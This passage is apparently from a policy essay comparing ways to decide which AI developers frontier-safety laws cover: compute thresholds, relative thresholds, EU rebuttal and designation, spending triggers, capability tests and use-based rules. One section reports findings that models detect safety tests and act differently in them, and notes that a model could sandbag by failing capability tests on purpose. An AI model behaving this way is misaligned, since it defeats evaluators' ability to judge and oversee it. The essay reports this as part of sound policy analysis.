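If some of the best models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the obvious remedy is to lower the threshold. On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a California bill to revise SB 53. It would set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, the same as the EU's, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). SB 27, a more restrictive bill introduced the same day, combines a 10^25 FLOP threshold with a spending test, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). State Senator Scott Wiener also wants to lower the threshold that determines which companies must publish safety plans, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

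Better training methods could cancel out a tenfold cut in the threshold before it took effect. Californian bills usually take effect in the January after they pass (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026), so AB 1 would probably take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of the legislature voted to treat it as urgent. That would be a little over four years after American officials first chose 10^26. If methods improve threefold a year, about 10^24 operations would then achieve what took 10^26 in 2023, and the new threshold of 10^25 would be ten times too high to cover the same capabilities. At the slowest rate in Anson Ho's range, the necessary cut would be about twelvefold, and 10^25 would be nearly right.

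### How many models exceed each threshold

All this assumes that 10^26 was the right number in 2023, which nobody has shown. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) finds no strong technical basis for it and points out that no model on the market had reached 10^26 when the Biden administration adopted it. The EU's threshold was low enough to cover GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, which Epoch AI has put at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025.

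Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, from 12 developers. It projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, roughly 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast that by the end of 2028 there would be between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 and between 103 and 306 above 10^25. (Both are 90 percent ranges.)

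Near-term forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP may be too high. They extrapolate from the growth of training runs, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. Few developers publish their training compute, so any count of models above a threshold relies mostly on outsiders' estimates.

The Center for Data Innovation concludes that a threshold meant to capture a handful of systems will soon capture a couple of hundred. This is correct about models but exaggerates the burden on companies. The 30 models of 2025 came from only 12 developers. At the same ratio, 200 models would come from 80 developers, and probably fewer, because the large companies keep releasing new versions. The count is also a running total, so it doesn't fall when a developer withdraws an old model.

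### A fixed threshold and a moving one

Over time, a fixed threshold covers more unremarkable models and misses more capable ones, as the Institute for Law & AI warned. Dean Ball made the same point in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, noting that models with only 8 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release.

Legislators could instead set a relative threshold, at some fraction of the compute used in the largest training run so far. To compare the two, suppose that the largest run to date took 10^27 FLOP, that the largest runs grow fourfold each year, and that methods become three times as efficient each year. Suppose also that one law has a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, while another covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, which at the start is also 10^26 FLOP.

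| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run so far | 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 6.4 × 10^28 |
| Fixed threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Relative threshold | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 6.4 × 10^27 |
| Compute that buys what 10^26 bought at the start | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

A company that always trains with 3 percent of the leader's compute starts below both the fixed and the relative threshold. A year later, its run takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the fixed law covers it. The relative law never does, because the company's share of the leader's compute stays the same. Companies like this one are why forecasts of the number of models above a fixed threshold climb steeply. For a threshold at a tenth of the largest run, Kumar and Manning's median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 models a year through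 2028.

The relative law keeps the number of covered models stable by exempting increasingly capable models. In the third year, the trailing company uses about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, with methods 27 times as efficient as at the start. With the original methods, it would have needed 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about fifty times the largest run at the start. Some models also fall outside both laws. A developer that uses 10^25 FLOP in the third year can train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, enough for either law to cover it then.

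How much these exemptions matter depends on the kind of danger. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is about as dangerous whether or not better models exist. For cyberattacks, a model's position relative to the frontier matters more, because defenders with newer models may already have found and fixed the flaws that an older one can exploit. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives another reason to watch the frontier. It argues that the developers with the most compute tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives everyone else some time to prepare before those capabilities spread.

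Legislators therefore have to decide what the threshold is for. In this example, it would have to fall by two-thirds each year to keep covering the same capability, or rise fourfold each year to follow the frontier. After three years, the rising threshold would be more than 1,700 times the falling one, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 would be far from both.

To set a relative threshold, regulators also need to know the size of the largest run, and they mostly don't. If the leader used 10^27 FLOP, as David Sacks supposed, a threshold at one tenth would be 10^26. If the leader used 2 × 10^26, the threshold should be 2 × 10^25, and a regulator who believed Sacks would wrongly exempt models between 2 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A rival's secret run could also change a developer's legal position halfway through training. Since "the largest run so far" can only go up, one huge and wasteful run would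 raise the threshold permanently.

A regulator could avoid most of these problems by collecting compute figures confidentially, leaving out old or anomalous runs, and announcing one number each January that applies all year, so that developers could plan around it. The number would still be wrong if the largest run belonged to a foreign company that did not report it.

The $100 million cost test in SB 1047 was a simpler way to move the threshold. Ball observed that it effectively raised the compute threshold as prices fell. Suppose $100 million buys exactly 10^26 operations when a law passes, and the price then halves. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations now costs $75 million, so the law no longer covers it. This method doesn't require anyone to know the size of the largest training run, but the threshold can only rise as compute gets cheaper, so it gives no protection against capable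 models that need little compute. New York's original act also had a $100 million floor. The legislature removed it in March 2026, along with a provision covering distilled models, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

### What goes into the count

Two regulators with the same threshold can disagree about whether a model exceeds it if they count compute differently. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data. SB 53's definition, as the California Department of Technology sets it out, doesn't mention synthetic data or failed runs.

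The difference can decide a close case. Here is an invented model under both rules:

| Activity | Compute | SB 53 | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 10^25 | Not mentioned | Counts |
| An earlier run that the developer abandoned | 4 × 10^25 | Not mentioned | Probably does not count |
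| Total on the narrowest reading | | 8.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |

The model is below California's threshold under California's method of counting compute but would be above it under the EU's. It is far above the EU's own threshold under either method. Some developers may also arrange their training to stay below a threshold.

There is good reason to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, since the model learns from that data. It is harder to decide whether to count abandoned runs. If the developer threw away everything a run produced, the run added nothing to the finished model except perhaps some lessons for the engineers. Counting its compute would make the total a better measure of how much the developer can afford, but a worse measure of the model's capabilities.

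Training that a developer splits among several data centres counts in full under both laws, because neither definition refers to location. Large companies have ordinary reasons to split it. Ball's example is a developer that needs ten gigawatts of power and finds it easier to get two gigawatts in each of five places. But splitting the training makes the total harder to verify, because the operator of one site sees only that site's share. Heim and Koessler point out that the company renting out the chips can check the figure, but this point is weaker when there are several such companies.

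Neither law requires great accuracy. The EU guidelines let a provider use any estimation method that it believes is accurate to within 30 percent. If the estimate for the invented model is 8.5 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from about 6 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26, so the model could fall on either side of California's threshold. But 30 percent corresponds to only about three months of progress if training methods improve threefold a year. Regulators would gain little by demanding a more exact count while leaving the threshold unchanged for years.

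Many companies also adapt models that others trained. If a small firm downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars, the result is apparently still a frontier model under California's rules, because the count includes the original run. But the firm is not a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. Similarly, under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out how much that was, it should instead compare the modification's compute with a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

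### Rebuttal and designation in the EU

The legal test in the EU's AI Act is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. It defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold, or will exceed it, has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue in the same notification that, exceptionally, the model does not pose systemic risk. If the arguments fail, the model remains covered.

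Allowing rebuttals puts the work on the company that has the information. Suppose compliance costs a provider $5 million and preparing a rebuttal costs $500,000. The provider will try if it thinks its chance of success is better than one in ten. A company whose model is plainly behind the frontier will therefore try, while one whose model is at the frontier won't, provided the Commission would accept fewer than one in ten bad arguments. The Commission's staff must be able to judge the evidence, but they don't have to find the harmless models themselves.

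However, the provider chooses the evidence and has a strong incentive to pick tests on which its model did poorly. A model may score low only because nobody tried hard to bring out its full capabilities. This is again Hurwicz's problem of misreporting, and the Commission can reduce it by running its own tests.

A model below the threshold is treated as posing systemic risk only if the Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Outsiders can observe some of these criteria, which makes designation practical for a popular small model. Designation is much less useful for a model that few outsiders have tried,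 and its provider has no reason to draw attention to it.

The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects. The AI Act lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as grounds for a change.

### California's annual review

SB 53 has no procedure for developers to rebut a model's classification or for regulators to designate models below the threshold. Models are classified by whether they exceed 10^26 operations, regardless of how dangerous they are. The only formal means of correction is an annual report by the Department of Technology, which must consider whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit the frontier and send its recommendations to the legislature. The legislature does not have to act on them.

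Earlier proposals gave officials more power. SB 1047, as the California Legislature passed it in 2024, would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, with a board's approval. As late as July 2025, a draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Legislators then amended the bill to address opponents' concerns, and the final law provides only for recommendations from the department.

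The department's recommendations must also align the state's definitions with any federal ones, to the extent that those are consistent with the law's purposes (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). If Congress set a threshold of 10^26 in federal law, the department would have to explain why California needed a lower one.

The first report is due by January 1, 2027. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed the deadline but no filing, and the department appears to have published no recommendation on any of the three definitions by early December. California released a separate report on AI safety on November 18, which the Government Operations Agency wrote in response to a September executive order. The Governor of California announced recommendations from that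 report, but they concern what developers must do, such as independent testing, and do not include a new definition.

AB 1 carries out recommendations from the November report, but Mowshowitz notes that the December bills go further in places, so the drafters may have chosen the figure of 10^25 themselves. The bill would also define a large frontier developer by research spending of more than $100 million a year, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Legislators proposed these new definitions before the department's deadline.

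The department may not have learned much that would help its review. It accepted public comments only until June 1, 2026, before news of the Hugging Face incident and six months before Anthropic's disclosure about the Claude models. It also told people not to include confidential or proprietary information, which for most developers would include their training compute, and warned that it might publish responses with the respondents' names. The section of the law that orders the review gives the department no power to demand compute figures, so the officials judging whether 10^26 still marks the frontier may not know how much compute frontier models use.

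### Which design asks less of the regulator

California's design needs less knowledge to run day to day. An official only has to know whether a developer's total exceeds 10^26, while the Commission has to evaluate rebuttals and look for dangerous models below its threshold. But California's design works well only if the threshold is right, because it alone decides every case. The legislature can correct a single mistake only by changing the threshold for everybody, and it needs evidence about the whole industry to do that sensibly.

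The EU's design works better when the threshold is wrong. If 10^25 is too low, providers of harmless models can submit evidence that their models are harmless. If it is too high, the Commission can add a model without waiting for new legislation, though only if someone has noticed the model. This design therefore requires more staff and expertise but much less foresight, which is what regulators of frontier AI most obviously lack. The Center for Data Innovation would go further by having Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. Officials would have to decide which capabilities matter and how to measure them before the law could cover anyone.

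The burden of proof matters most when nobody can tell how dangerous a model is. In the EU, the provider must make the case for exempting a model above the threshold, and the Commission must make the case for covering one below it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model stays on the side where the threshold put it. In the earlier invented example, covering a harmless model wasted $5 million, while missing a dangerous one gave up $195 million. If the real costs are anywhere near as unequal, a regulator who knows little should prefer a low threshold that providers can rebut to a high threshold with a power to designate models below it. Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 without adding a rebuttal would mean that a developer with a harmless model above the new line could get it exempted only by persuading the legislature to move the line again.

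## Other ways to decide who is covered

According to premise 5, no other trigger does better than training compute, given what regulators know. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the language model developer Cohere, urged governments to consider replacing compute or supplementing it with other measures. It contrasted compute with the birth weight below which doctors treat a newborn as at risk, which has a well-established link to harm. But a weak link to danger is a reason to drop compute only if another trigger works better.

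*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group convened by Governor Newsom, recommends considering how early anyone can tell whether a trigger applies, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Those criteria, together with regulators' limited knowledge and the burden on small companies, suggest four questions about any trigger: what the regulator must already know, whether anyone can measure it before training ends, how easily it goes wrong, and how much it burdens small developers. Compute can be measured before training ends and puts little burden on small developers. However, it goes wrong easily, and regulators need to know much more to set the threshold than to apply it.

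### Capability and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability beyond which a model is too dangerous to develop or release without further safeguards. One might be the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. A risk threshold instead states how much harm is acceptable and at what probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that limits how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. Other industries already have such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight.

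Koessler and colleagues argue that compute, capability and risk thresholds should be used for different purposes. Compute should be the first filter, as Heim and Koessler also recommended. Capability is a better guide to risk than compute, and should determine whether a developer needs more safeguards before it takes a risky step such as releasing a model. Risk is the underlying concern, but estimates of it are still too unreliable to settle such decisions. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds.

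In an invented example, officials decide that a model may add at most one in 1,000 to the yearly probability of a successful biological attack, and they believe that 20 groups a year make a serious attempt. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by about one in 20,000. Researchers look for the level of biological skill at which a model would help that much, and that level becomes the capability threshold. If there are really 200 attempts a year, the permitted increase is about one in 200,000 and the threshold should be much stricter. Nobody knows the number of attempts, which is one reason Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

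Capability and risk thresholds mostly determine what a developer must do rather than who is covered, so they are less direct alternatives to compute thresholds than they seem. A developer cannot find out that its model is above a capability threshold until someone tests it, so the law has to specify which models need testing. It cannot require tests only for dangerous models, because the tests are needed to identify them.

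Developers also can't properly test a model's abilities until most of the training is done, so a duty to protect the model from theft during training could hardly depend on the results. Ball and Ramakrishnan add in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that a law triggered by dangerous abilities would reward developers for not looking for them. This matters because the public depends on the same developers for most of what it knows about the risks.

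### How far anyone can trust the tests

A dangerous-capability test is supposed to measure the most a model can do, but the result depends heavily on how hard the testers try. They can give the model a single question and mark the answer, or let it work for hours with a web browser and programming tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR showing that, on certain tasks for agents, such choices changed measured ability much more than switching model versions did. The same model could therefore test below a capability threshold in one laboratory and above it in another.

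Models can now also recognise many tests. In 2026 Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

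Models are becoming more aware that they are being tested. Anthropic examined transcripts of its automated audits for internal signs that this awareness had influenced a concrete choice by the model. It found them in 43 percent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company gave little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, listed Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these models.

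Most of this evidence concerns tests of how a model tends to behave, which are easier to distort than tests of what it can do. A model that detects it is being tested can easily act more honestly than usual, but it cannot write a working attack on a computer network unless it has the skill. It could still hide that skill by failing on purpose. Passing a capability test is therefore strong evidence of an ability, while failing one may mean only that the testers did not bring the ability out. Regulators can rely on capability tests to add a model to those they cover, but should be much more cautious about using them to exempt one.

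### A secret test of hacking ability

The US government adopted a capability trigger in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the order gave federal agencies until August 1 to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The framework for these models is voluntary, so a developer that misjudges whether its model is covered does not break the law.

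Developers could easily misjudge whether a model is covered. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, pointed out that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" and apparently leaves the definition to the classified process. A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, but it cannot work this out for itself, as it could under a compute threshold. Some of the secrecy is justified, because developers could train models to do well or badly on a published test. But a mandatory law with secret criteria would be hard to defend as a general rule announced in advance.

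Officials also need access to the models they must measure. Earlier agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, before and after release, but did not include every frontier company, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. Even a good test of hacking ability would not identify a model that was dangerous only in biology.

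### A general capability index

Regulators could avoid choosing among dangers by measuring general ability. Epoch AI, for example, publishes an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. A law could cover any model within a certain distance of the highest score. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks.

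An index would handle changes in training methods better than a compute threshold. It would cover a highly capable model whether the developer had used 10^25 operations or 10^27, and whether the ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or distillation. Outsiders could also run the benchmarks on any model they had access to. Developers usually want high scores to attract customers, so a company that deliberately scored badly to avoid regulation would make its product look worse to them. A company does not have this incentive for a model it keeps for its own use.

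The timing is worse than with compute, because a score is available only once there is a model to test. A company may predict a planned model's score from its smaller experiments, but a regulator could not easily check the prediction. A one-year margin also covers a narrower range of scores when progress slows. If the best score rises 12 points a year, the margin covers models up to 12 points behind the leader. If progress slows to 3 points a year, a model 4 points behind falls outside the law, though it is nearly as capable as the best one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that any threshold written into law should be open to revision.

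A model can also be dangerous without being generally capable. One trained on biological data might score poorly on benchmarks in law, mathematics and programming while being very useful to someone designing a virus. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate triggers for particular risks, but this again requires deciding which abilities are dangerous. Benchmarks also stop being informative once models get nearly everything right, so whoever maintains the index has to keep replacing them. This would be a legal problem if a private organisation maintained the index, because its choice of tests would determine which companies a law covered.

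### The cost of testing everyone

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. The publication Transformer replied that measuring dangerous abilities directly, instead of using compute thresholds, would mean running expensive tests on every new model, which large companies could afford but many startups could not. Nearly all the tests would also be wasted on obviously harmless models.

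In the earlier invented example, 12 of the year's 1,000 models were above the compute threshold, including five of the six dangerous ones. Testing the other 988 would find one more dangerous model, even if the tests were perfect. Covering a dangerous model had a net benefit of $195 million, so the extra testing would be worthwhile only if each test cost less than about $197,000. A trial with human volunteers could well cost more than that, though an automated benchmark would cost much less.

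Transformer's argument is weaker once the threshold has become outdated. When only two of the six dangerous models are above it, testing the models below it would find the other four, and would be worth the cost at up to about $789,000 per test. Transformer's claim that frontier language models had consistently been those with the most training compute is also harder to accept after Anthropic's disclosure.

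Still, the argument holds against any proposal to test for danger without first choosing which companies to test. It does not show that the choice should be based on compute. A law that applied only to companies spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research would exempt startups at least as well as a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It would even exempt a young company that spent $300 million on one very large training run and little else.

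Transformer rejected spending as a trigger, arguing that the money spent on a model is less closely related to its performance than compute is, and that many alternatives to compute can be measured only after release. It gave no data for the first claim, and the second does not apply to a company's research budget, which is known well before any release. Both objections also concern measures of a single model or its reception, not a company's total spending.

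### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose using total spending as the trigger. In their sample statute, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means work to train models on large and varied data with the stated or foreseeable aim of matching or surpassing typical human reasoning across many tasks. They offer the wording as an illustration, and say that a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on compute. They estimate that between five and ten American companies are at the frontier.

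This is entity-based regulation, meaning that features of the developer determine whether the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare it with bank regulation. American drug law applies mainly to individual products, which makes sense because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes the pill more dangerous. A bank's products can quickly become dangerous if the bank starts managing its risks badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, because a model's safety depends on what its developer keeps doing with it.

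Some of the dangers they describe do not come from any model. A developer might fail to protect a discovery about training methods, which a foreign government could steal and use to build powerful models of its own. The developer might also hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop reckless decisions. Other dangers come from models in combination. One model may be an excellent autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, while a much weaker one has that knowledge. A company that let them work together could create a risk that testing each separately would miss. Hundreds of small models working in parallel could also be more dangerous than one large model, even if each took little compute to train.

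A law that regulates models also has to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software, and requiring a full safety report after every minor change would be unreasonable. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would not need a definition of a new model. A covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems, and would report major decisions between these reports.

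These are strong arguments for company-wide duties, but such duties do not require a spending trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves describe a hybrid law that would cover everything risky a developer does once it has trained a single model with 10^26 FLOP. That law could require the same precautions against theft and sabotage as a law triggered by spending. SB 53 already works partly this way.

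The case for using spending as the *trigger* is narrower. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than their methods, so legislators would need to update a spending figure less often, and people without technical training could judge when it was out of date. A spending trigger also avoids some difficult questions about compute. For instance, if a model keeps learning after release, a regulator counting training operations has to decide whether to include all the computation from its use. And if a covered model finds a more efficient way to train its successor, someone must decide whether to cover a successor that falls below the threshold.

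Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models strengthens this case. If all of a company's models fell below 10^26 FLOP, neither SB 53 nor the hybrid law would cover the company, however capable those models were. A spending trigger would cover it if it spent enough on research, as frontier companies usually do. Research spending includes the experiments, abandoned runs and teacher models that a narrow count of one model's compute can leave out.

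Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators have dealt with such tricks before, as with the common-control tests in banking law, and that evasion would be obvious in so small an industry. This is convincing for deliberate evasion, but honest disagreements about accounting could be harder to settle. A cloud company might buy chips that it uses partly for research and partly to serve customers, and the legal definition of research depends on its aim. Tax authorities already have to distinguish research from other spending, so the problem is manageable, but regulators would need access to accounts that private companies do not publish.

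They find it harder to answer the objection that the law would miss dangerous models behind the frontier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns against generic developer-level thresholds for a related reason, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation can build an influential and potentially risky model. The warning mostly concerns general measures of business size, such as the number of employees, which would also cover enormous companies from other industries that were only trying out AI. Counting only AI research would avoid covering those companies but could still miss small organisations that build risky models.

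A fixed spending trigger becomes outdated just as a fixed compute threshold does. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, and the whole budget goes on compute, an ability that costs $1 billion to develop today will cost about $37 million in three years. Salaries do not fall like this, so the real decline would be slower. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based regulation may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely. They think it would still be necessary, because the most advanced companies would continue to create dangers of their own, but they admit they have no very good answer for less advanced models.

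### Revenue, training cost and combinations

Revenue is easier to establish than research spending, because companies already record it for their accounts and taxes. It is also known before a training run starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. A new laboratory can spend billions of dollars of investors' money before it sells anything, and a supermarket chain can have large revenue without training any models. Revenue is more useful for deciding how heavy a burden a company can bear, and the three state laws use it this way.

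A trigger based on training cost is closer to a compute threshold. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) would cover a developer that has used at least $5 million worth of computing power to develop a general-purpose model and at least $100 million worth in total for the models it developed in the past 12 months. The bill values computing power at the market price of renting it in the cloud, so salaries and data don't count, and a company that owns its chips cannot get below these thresholds by reporting a low internal price. The bill is therefore narrower than Reason Foundation's description of it, which was that it skips the compute threshold and covers whoever spent those amounts.

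If renting a chip costs $2 an hour and the chip completes 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations in that time, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that trained ten models in a year with 8 × 10^24 FLOP each would be covered, although no single model reached even the EU's threshold. Adding up a year's models fixes one of the weaknesses of California's trigger. The other features of a cost trigger remain, including that the amount of compute needed to reach it tends to rise as compute gets cheaper.

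The bill's duties also apply to the developer rather than to a particular model. A covered company would have to publish regular assessments of whichever of its models, released or not, would be most dangerous without safeguards. It could leave low-risk models out of its safety protocol if it explained how it chose them. LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025) showed the bill still in committee in March 2026.

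Legislators can also combine measures, and joining them with "and" rather than "or" can greatly narrow who is covered. SB 1047 required both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost. SB 3444, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, defines a frontier model by either one. Developers might want to be covered by that bill, because it would limit their liability for critical harms if they met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol. The federal FRONTIER Act would use revenue and AI spending together for its upper tiers, and Anthropic has also proposed a combined trigger.

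Suppose that a compute threshold catches 80 percent of dangerous developers and 10 percent of harmless ones, that a spending trigger catches 90 percent and 5 percent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The two rules then give:

| Rule | Dangerous developers covered | Harmless developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Both compute and spending | 72% | 0.5% |
| Either compute or spending | 98% | 14.5% |

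In practice, the mistakes would overlap, because both measures reflect a company's size and would miss a small company with a dangerous model. The "either" rule would therefore cover less than 98 percent of dangerous developers. It is still the better choice when the duties are light and missing a dangerous developer would be very harmful. The "both" rule makes sense for burdensome duties. One law could use "either" for reporting and "both" for expensive audits.

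A combination could also include something besides size. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds ignore the computation a model uses after training, and recommends keeping them as a first screen, with other rules for what happens later. A capability test that lets a model think for a long time would reflect that computation. Another possible addition is the number of users, which the EU's Digital Services Act uses to apply stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But nobody knows how many people will use a model until after its release, and the developer of an open-weight model may never know.

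### Regulating uses

Some critics of compute thresholds would prefer to regulate what people do with AI. The same model can write a poem, assess a loan application or help to attack a power station, and its training compute does not distinguish between these uses. Rules for uses can draw on what banking regulators already know about loans and medical regulators about diagnosis, without a theory of how models work. Much of this knowledge is dispersed in Hayek's sense, meaning that it is spread among many people. Such rules can also cover harmful uses of models too small for any compute threshold to cover, while leaving developers free to experiment.

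The economist Samuel Hammond argued in *Ninety five theses on AI* (2024) that regulating by use or risk often reaches much further than compute thresholds do, though it may sound friendlier to markets. Hammond gave the EU's AI Act as an example. Hammond preferred compute thresholds as a temporary way to pick out the leading laboratories for safety tests and disclosures, and argued that such requirements are not a meaningful barrier to a company that can afford a training run of $100 million or more.

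The total cost of compliance can easily support Hammond's position. To use invented figures, if ten frontier developers each pay $5 million to comply with a law, the total is $50 million, but if 100,000 businesses that use AI each pay $2,000, it is $200 million. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British regulation, also supports his position on economic grounds. It expects most of the gains from AI to come from people using it, so rules that discourage adoption could cost more than rules that slow development.

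Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators were considering until March 2025, would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Their example is a small business, and they note that the bill exempted users that the federal government classed as small, but the example applies equally to a medium-sized business. At least a dozen other states had proposed laws with the same basic framework.

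Use-based regulation can also be narrow, however. A rule that applied only to AI systems controlling power stations would affect very few businesses. Comparing the costs of the laws is also unfair if they have different purposes, since a compute threshold does nothing about biased loan decisions. *From Turing to Tomorrow* therefore treats frontier regulation as a complement to rules on uses.

Use-based rules have a more serious weakness than their cost, which is that they can miss the severe harms in premise 1. Someone planning a biological attack will not fill in an impact assessment. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a user is also unlikely to notice that a model learned to deceive people during training. In the Hugging Face incident, no customer was using the model, because OpenAI was testing it. A rule could treat such testing as a regulated use, but it would then apply to developers,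 and legislators would again have to decide which developers to cover.

An exchange under one of Ball's posts on Hyperdimensional shows how this debate shifts from which developers are covered to what they must do. A commenter argued that the EU's use-based rules were far too broad, and that this supported using compute to identify frontier laboratories. The reply was that requiring approval for models above a compute threshold could create a central planning agency. That is a reasonable worry about requiring approval, but an approval requirement triggered by spending could create the same agency, and a compute threshold with only reporting duties would not.

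### How the triggers compare

Premise 5 holds against dangerous-capability tests and risk estimates, because both depend on knowledge that regulators lack, and someone must choose whose models to test before testing can begin. It also holds against use-based rules for dangers that arise before anyone uses a model or from users who ignore the law. But it fails against AI research spending as a way to choose *companies*. Regulators can apply a spending trigger before training ends, and it would spare startups but cover a laboratory that spends heavily even if its best models fell below 10^26 FLOP. Nobody has shown that compute identifies dangerous companies more accurately than spending does.

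Compute still has an advantage when a duty concerns a particular model, since a company's budget does not show which of its models is dangerous. A cloud provider can also check a compute figure without seeing the developer's accounts. For light duties on developers, a law that covered any company above either a compute threshold or a research spending threshold would miss fewer dangerous companies than a law that used compute alone.

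| Trigger | What the regulator must know first | Measurable before training ends? | How it goes wrong | Cost to small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly how much compute risky models use | Yes | Better methods put capable models below it | Low if the threshold is high |
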